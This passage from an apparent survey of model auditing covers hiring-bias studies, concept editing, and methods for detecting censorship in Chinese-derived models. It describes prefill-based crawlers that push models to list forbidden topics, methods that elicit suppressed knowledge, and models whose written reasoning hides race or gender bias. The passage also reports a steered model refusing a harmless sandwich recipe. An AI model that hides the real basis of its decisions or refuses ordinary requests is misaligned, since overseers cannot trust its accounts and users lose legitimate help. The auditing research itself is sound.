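Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs". A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if by at most 15. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the claims without running the edits. It saw the original conversation and, in some conditions, could also use one of three white-box tools on the model: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an internal vector.

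None of the tools improved the predictions. This held with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the tools' prompts and settings. The tools did change the predictor's answers, but their helpful and misleading outputs cancelled out.

This differs sharply from the tests with planted secrets, and Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A planted secret often seems out of place. If a model's internal values represent the moon while it answers a question about cookery, the auditor has a strong clue. Something in the prompt, such as the names of the parameters, usually causes a natural behaviour, so finding it among the model's internal values is no surprise. The auditor needs to know which parts of the prompt affected the answer, and the tools almost never revealed that. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions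 stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the true claims.

A filter head might do better here because its query determines which properties of an item attract attention. It therefore concerns how a property is connected to a choice, not just whether the property is present. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causes may require access to a model's weights or circuits, but they did not test such a tool. They also excluded patching and steering because editing the model's internal values comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to forecast.

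Defenders of white-box tools often argue that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which the auditor can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

They also trained models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behaviour. Training improved the predictions considerably, to roughly the level of Opus, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompt. But a different model learned to make the same predictions equally well from the same data, so there was no sign that the models were using private knowledge of their own workings.

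A full CHIVE investigation costs one or two dollars. An auditor who can edit the input, such as the name or university on a job application, and rerun the model therefore has little reason to rely on the model's internal values. Karvonen and colleagues think white-box tools matter most when no clean edit exists, for instance when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

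## Studies of selection that nobody planted: hiring and political censorship

Researchers who plant a preference in a model know what an audit should find. When a preference comes from a developer's ordinary training, researchers first have to establish that it exists. They have done so for hiring, where many models treat job applicants differently because of race or gender, and for political censorship, where several Chinese models avoid subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. Their developers may have deliberately trained them to avoid these subjects, but no researcher created the avoidance for a test.

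### Hiring gaps that appear in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen 111 real CVs from IT workers. They gave each CV a name that suggested a Black or White man or woman and left the rest unchanged. They tried four warnings against discrimination, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With a simple prompt that included these warnings, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models.

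They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Although the warnings stayed in the prompt, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. Across the realistic settings, gaps averaged over the four warnings reached 12 points. When gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

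Small changes to the prompt could remove a racial gap or bring it back. When the prompt included Meta's company description and allowed only a yes or no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6–9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also required candidates to be in the top 10%. An employer who tested only one of these prompts could easily approve a biased model. Gaps of similar size remained after phrases praising diversity were removed from Meta's description, so those phrases don't seem to explain the direction of the bias.

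The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name suggested a different group, and none of its explanations mentioned either attribute.

Removing names from the CVs does not solve the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks used anonymous CVs that mentioned a college alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found a similar problem in Singapore with anonymised CVs in which languages hinted at ethnicity and hobbies at gender. Across 18 models, CVs that suggested Chinese or White men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women,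 so the bias doesn't always favour women or minorities.

### Affine concept editing

Because the warnings were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove information about race and gender from the models' internal values. They used affine concept editing, which moves every vector to a neutral position along a chosen direction. They followed these steps for each attribute in each layer.

They first ran the model on synthetic descriptions of people facing decisions on, for example, a job or credit application. They then averaged the model's internal values separately for two groups, such as Black and White applicants, to get the averages r₁ and r₂.

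The difference between the averages gives a direction, but some entries of a vector vary much more than others for reasons unrelated to race. Karvonen and Marks therefore divided each entry of the difference by that entry's standard deviation, σ, a step they call whitening:

direction = (r₁ − r₂) / σ

(They added a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) They then scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction u. The neutral position, b, is halfway between the two groups' averages along it:

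b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

When the model reads a CV, the edit moves each vector v to that position:

new v = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the group averages are (6, 4) and (2, 2), and the standard deviations are 4 and 2. The difference between the averages is (4, 2). Whitening divides this by the standard deviations to give (1, 1), and scaling to length 1 gives u = (1, 1)/√2. The group averages lie at 10/√2 and 4/√2 along this direction, so the midpoint is 7/√2. The vector (5, 4) lies at 9/√2, which is 2/√2 past the midpoint, so the edit subtracts (1, 1) and leaves (4, 3).

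After the edit, every vector has the same position along u, so later computations cannot use that position to tell the groups apart. Simply removing the direction would also do this, but it would move the vector to position zero, changing (5, 4) to (0.5, −0.5). This much bigger change may produce values unlike any the model normally handles. In early tests, simple removal worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that the Gemma-3 models were more sensitive because their internal values are unusually large.

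They applied affine concept editing to race and gender at every token and in every layer. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.10 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 in Gemma-3 12B. In prompts that had shown no bias, the share of applicants the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

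The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had built its directions from other texts. This helps identify the cause of the gap, because a college's name can suggest prestige or region as well as race. An auditor can't change only the name's racial associations by rewriting the prompt, but can approximate that change with access to the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues, who tested white-box tools with CHIVE, expected such tools to matter most when no clean edit to the prompt exists, and this seems to be such a case.

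Other work suggests that the edit may not always work on new prompts. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) edited Gemma's representation of race and reduced its racial bias by 37–57%, but they found that a seemingly harmless change to the prompt template could produce a different representation. They intervened at the last token, whereas Karvonen and Marks edited every token, which left fewer other ways for information about race to affect the decision. That may be why Karvonen and Marks's edit generalised better, but the studies also used different models and methods for finding the directions.

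### Editing the applicant's attributes or the hiring criterion

Affine concept editing changes an attribute that the model's criterion might use, but leaves the criterion itself unchanged. The equivalent for a model that selects fruit would be to stop it from choosing the peach by making peaches unrecognisable as fruit.

This edit should work whether the model selects applicants through filter heads, match flags or something else, but the employer has to know which attributes to remove. Some of the bias can remain if the criterion also uses something correlated with race that the edit leaves in place. The edit could also interfere with legitimate requests, such as checking whether a shortlist includes any women.

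In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) came closer to studying the criterion itself. They built a steering vector for expertise by contrasting statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", with statements by beginners. They then added or subtracted this vector while the model decided whether to hire each of 111 applicants for an IT job.

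| Model | Hired when steered towards beginner | Hired without steering | Hired when steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering clearly affected hiring, but this doesn't prove that the models normally use the direction to decide. Fuentes and Mueller also compared the expertise scores of accepted and rejected applicants, and concluded that the Gemma models were sensitive to expertise while Llama relied on other attributes. Yet steering towards beginner cut Llama's hiring rate by more than half, so an auditor with only the steering result might have mistaken expertise for Llama's main criterion.

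Fuentes and Mueller also looked for bias in answers to career questions. Gemma-2-2B's internal expertise scores were higher for users who said they were White or Black than for those who said they were Hispanic or Asian, but the reading level of the models' answers hardly changed with race or gender. They regard such differences as hidden biases that tests of behaviour can miss. The steering results make that plausible, but reading level is a narrow measure of behaviour, and a difference in an internal score does no harm unless it affects a decision.

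### Changes in the direction of bias

An auditor can learn a great deal without looking inside the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models on real US job postings. For each posting they created pairs of applicants who differed only in name, one typically Black and one typically White, and asked whether to call each applicant. This gave 24,024 pairs per model. They calculated the racial gap as

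gap = (pairs where only the White applicant got a call − pairs where only the Black applicant did) / (all pairs)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants, slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap found in a field experiment with large US employers. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White applicants. Seven clearly favoured Black applicants, by as much as 3.01 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Two more had gaps in the same direction that were no longer significant after correcting for testing many models, and the other four showed no significant gap.

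The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku.

The change between generations is striking, but only one of the models dates from 2023. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant bias on race or gender, but it might still show bias with other prompts. Gao and colleagues used a single short prompt, without the descriptions of company culture that brought out bias in the earlier hiring study.

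In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) looked for the source of the newer pattern by comparing ten models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training increased the advantages of women and Black applicants roughly fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled applicants. Across 20 post-trained models, women were selected 13% more often than equally qualified men, and disabled applicants 6% less often than others.

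They also compared the internal values of three models before and after post-training. In the largest Olmo-3 model, post-training shifted the final layer's representations of women and Black applicants towards a decision to hire, and those of disabled applicants slightly away. These shifts match the model's behaviour but don't identify the components responsible. Post-training alone can't explain the reversal that Gao and colleagues found, because GPT-3.5-turbo had also been post-trained. Changes in how developers post-train models are a more likely explanation.

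The wording of the job advertisement also affects how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models with pairs of advertisements for the same job. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. An auditor who knew only that newer models tend to favour Black applicants could therefore predict the wrong result for a particular employer.

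All of these audits started with attributes that the researchers already suspected. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of attributes. A language model reads 30 applications, proposes attributes that might affect the decision, and writes versions of the applications with and without each one. The program then tests whether each attribute changes the tested model's decisions. It discards any attribute that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed, since that preference is not hidden.

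On the CVs from the earlier hiring study, this method found gaps of about 3–5 points that favoured women and applicants with typically Black names. It also found that QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require Spanish. In a test with planted biases, the method detected 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly discarded all 40 that the model stated openly.

The method gives an auditor much of what a bank of known criteria would, without needing the model's queries. But it can't find a preference for an attribute that the language model fails to propose. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that separating the exact causes of a bias would require more than black-box testing. For example, QwQ's preference for Spanish speakers seems to be partly about ethnicity or culture, not just about speaking another language.

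Models also differ in how often their responses reveal hidden preferences. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore worthwhile, but an auditor should not treat the absence of such mentions as evidence of fairness.

Llama-3.3-70B would be a good subject for a test of filter heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues discovered the heads in this model, and in the fourteen-model audit it favoured women but showed no significant racial gap. An auditor could look for the preference for women in the heads' queries, but would first have to check that it also appears when the model chooses from a list. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no about one applicant at a time, and filter heads matter much less for yes-or-no questions.

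### How to search for forbidden subjects

An auditor checking for censorship may not know which subjects to ask about. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a crawler that makes the model suggest them. It starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and prefills the model's answer with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", so the model continues the list. With a reasoning model, the crawler can prefill the reasoning instead.

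The crawler keeps up to ten suggestions from each list and removes duplicates. For each new subject, it has the model write six requests for help and then tries to get answers to them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the crawler records the subject as forbidden and uses it to search for related ones. This check matters because a model made to begin a list of forbidden subjects may invent some.

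Rager and colleagues first tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, whose safety training data is public. It found 83% of the 36 kinds of request that the model had learned to refuse. Asking the model for a list found 77% with fewer prompts, so the crawler offered little advantage on this model.

The crawler was much more useful with DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on the output of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Direct questions did not reveal that the model refused to discuss subjects such as Taiwan, human rights and protests, but the crawler did. The original Llama model answered questions on the same subjects.

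The crawler also found this censorship in a DeepSeek-R1-70B model that Perplexity, an AI search company, had retrained to remove it. The retrained model's 8-bit version, which uses less memory, refused questions on ten groups of subjects that the full-precision version answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had deployed the 8-bit version, so an audit of the full-precision version would have falsely reassured customers. The company later fixed the problem.

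### Refusal and suppressed reasoning as directions

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, measured censorship inside models. They first gave each prompt a refusal score by sampling several openings of the model's answer. Each opening counted as 1 if it was a refusal, −1 if it was compliant and 0 if it was unclear, weighted by the model's probability of producing it. For example, if 70% of the probability is on refusals, 20% on compliance and 10% on unclear openings, the score is 0.5.

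They used these scores to find a direction that separates refusals from compliance in eight safety-trained models. The method resembles the ones that produced earlier refusal directions, but it gives clearer examples more weight and measures every prompt from a neutral starting point:

position = (h − h₀)·u

Here h is the prompt's internal vector, h₀ is the average for prompts with unclear responses, and u is the refusal direction. The position correlated fairly well with the refusal score.

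Cyberey and Evans found a second sign of censorship in DeepSeek-derived models. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but on some subjects they end it immediately. The researchers call this thought suppression. They tested three models with harmful requests and with questions likely to be sensitive for the Chinese government.

| DeepSeek-derived model | Harmful requests refused | Reasoning skipped on harmful requests | Sensitive questions refused | Reasoning skipped on sensitive questions |
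|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 6.6% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 23.0% | 5.1% | 32.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 25.7% | 2.9% | 43.6% | 74.8% |

The models skipped their reasoning on at most 3% of harmless requests. The 7B model answered about 44% of the sensitive questions without reasoning and without a recognisable refusal, and these answers often followed the Chinese government's position. Rager and colleagues' crawler would miss this form of censorship because it records only refusals.

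Cyberey and Evans scored thought suppression using the first token after the marker that opens the reasoning. A double line break there means the model is about to skip its reasoning, and a single one means it will continue. The score is the probability of a double line break minus the probability of a single one. They used this score to find a thought-suppression direction in the 7B model. A prompt's position along this direction correlated more closely with the score than its position along the refusal direction did with refusal.

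To check whether the direction affects behaviour, they moved each vector to the neutral position, much as affine concept editing does, and then pushed it a chosen distance:

new h = h − (the part of h − h₀ along u) + λv

The vector v points along u, and λ sets how far to push. At λ = 0, the model was about equally likely to skip its reasoning or continue. Negative values made it more likely to reason and positive values less likely. This is good evidence that the direction controls whether the model reasons.

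These steering results are weaker evidence about what an uncensored answer would be. With λ = −1, the model listed reasons why the Tiananmen Square protests are a taboo subject in China. When asked about Taiwan, it acknowledged that the issue was complex at λ = −0.5 and recognised Taiwan as an independent nation at λ = −1.5. The steering strength changed the political position, so an auditor can't assume that the strongest setting shows what the model would have said without censorship.

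Suppressed reasoning also doesn't seem to cause most refusals by itself. Rager and colleagues forced DeepSeek-R1-70B to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, and it refused only three. They also reported that the difference between the scores of "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of the answer became 3.43 times as large. They interpret this as a greater tendency to refuse, but that follows only if "Sorry" already had the higher score. If "Okay" did, the larger difference would mean a weaker tendency to refuse. The low number of refusals is easier to interpret, and it suggests that skipped reasoning is more useful for detecting censorship than for explaining it.

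Both directions measure what the model does once it has recognised a forbidden subject such as Taiwan or Tiananmen. Neither contains the criterion that picks out those subjects as forbidden. An operator could use the directions to weaken censorship in general, but not to make the model discuss one subject and avoid another.

### Testing audit tools on censored models

Censored models also provide a test of whether tools that find planted secrets work on natural ones. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, wrote 90 questions that two Qwen3 models often answered falsely but sometimes answered correctly. The correct answers show that the models have at least some of the relevant knowledge. The researchers counted how many known facts each method drew out.

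Several black-box methods worked well, including text completion without the chat format, which was also the best tool in AuditBench. Another was putting 16 questions on unrelated subjects, with truthful answers, before the real question. Both methods also worked on much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. But having the model write the user's next message, the second-best tool in AuditBench, made the answers less honest. A method that works on planted secrets may therefore not work on natural ones.

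Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model on general examples of honesty also raised the share of facts it revealed over ten answers to each question, from 26% to 73%. The examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so they could not have taught the model these facts. No method removed all the false answers.

The simplest approach to detecting falsehoods worked well. Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and its judgement was nearly as accurate as that of an uncensored model. Probes took less compute and did about as well in the smaller model, but they did worse in the larger one. A sparse autoencoder mostly revealed features tied to words already in the text. Access to the model's internals added less here than in the hiring study, where it helped to separate race from a college's other associations and then reduced the bias.

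Examining a model's internals may be more useful when an auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) searched for internal features that one model has and another lacks. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. Across 30 prompts, strengthening it made Qwen's answers more favourable to the party and weakening it made them less so, while similar steering hardly affected Llama. These interventions tested the feature's causal effect, but its discovery was not fully independent of black-box testing, because Rager and colleagues' results had suggested what to look for.

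Most of the features that the method flagged did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. One that did, to the researchers' surprise, controlled whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused requests on copyright grounds. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted texts but usually made up the words.
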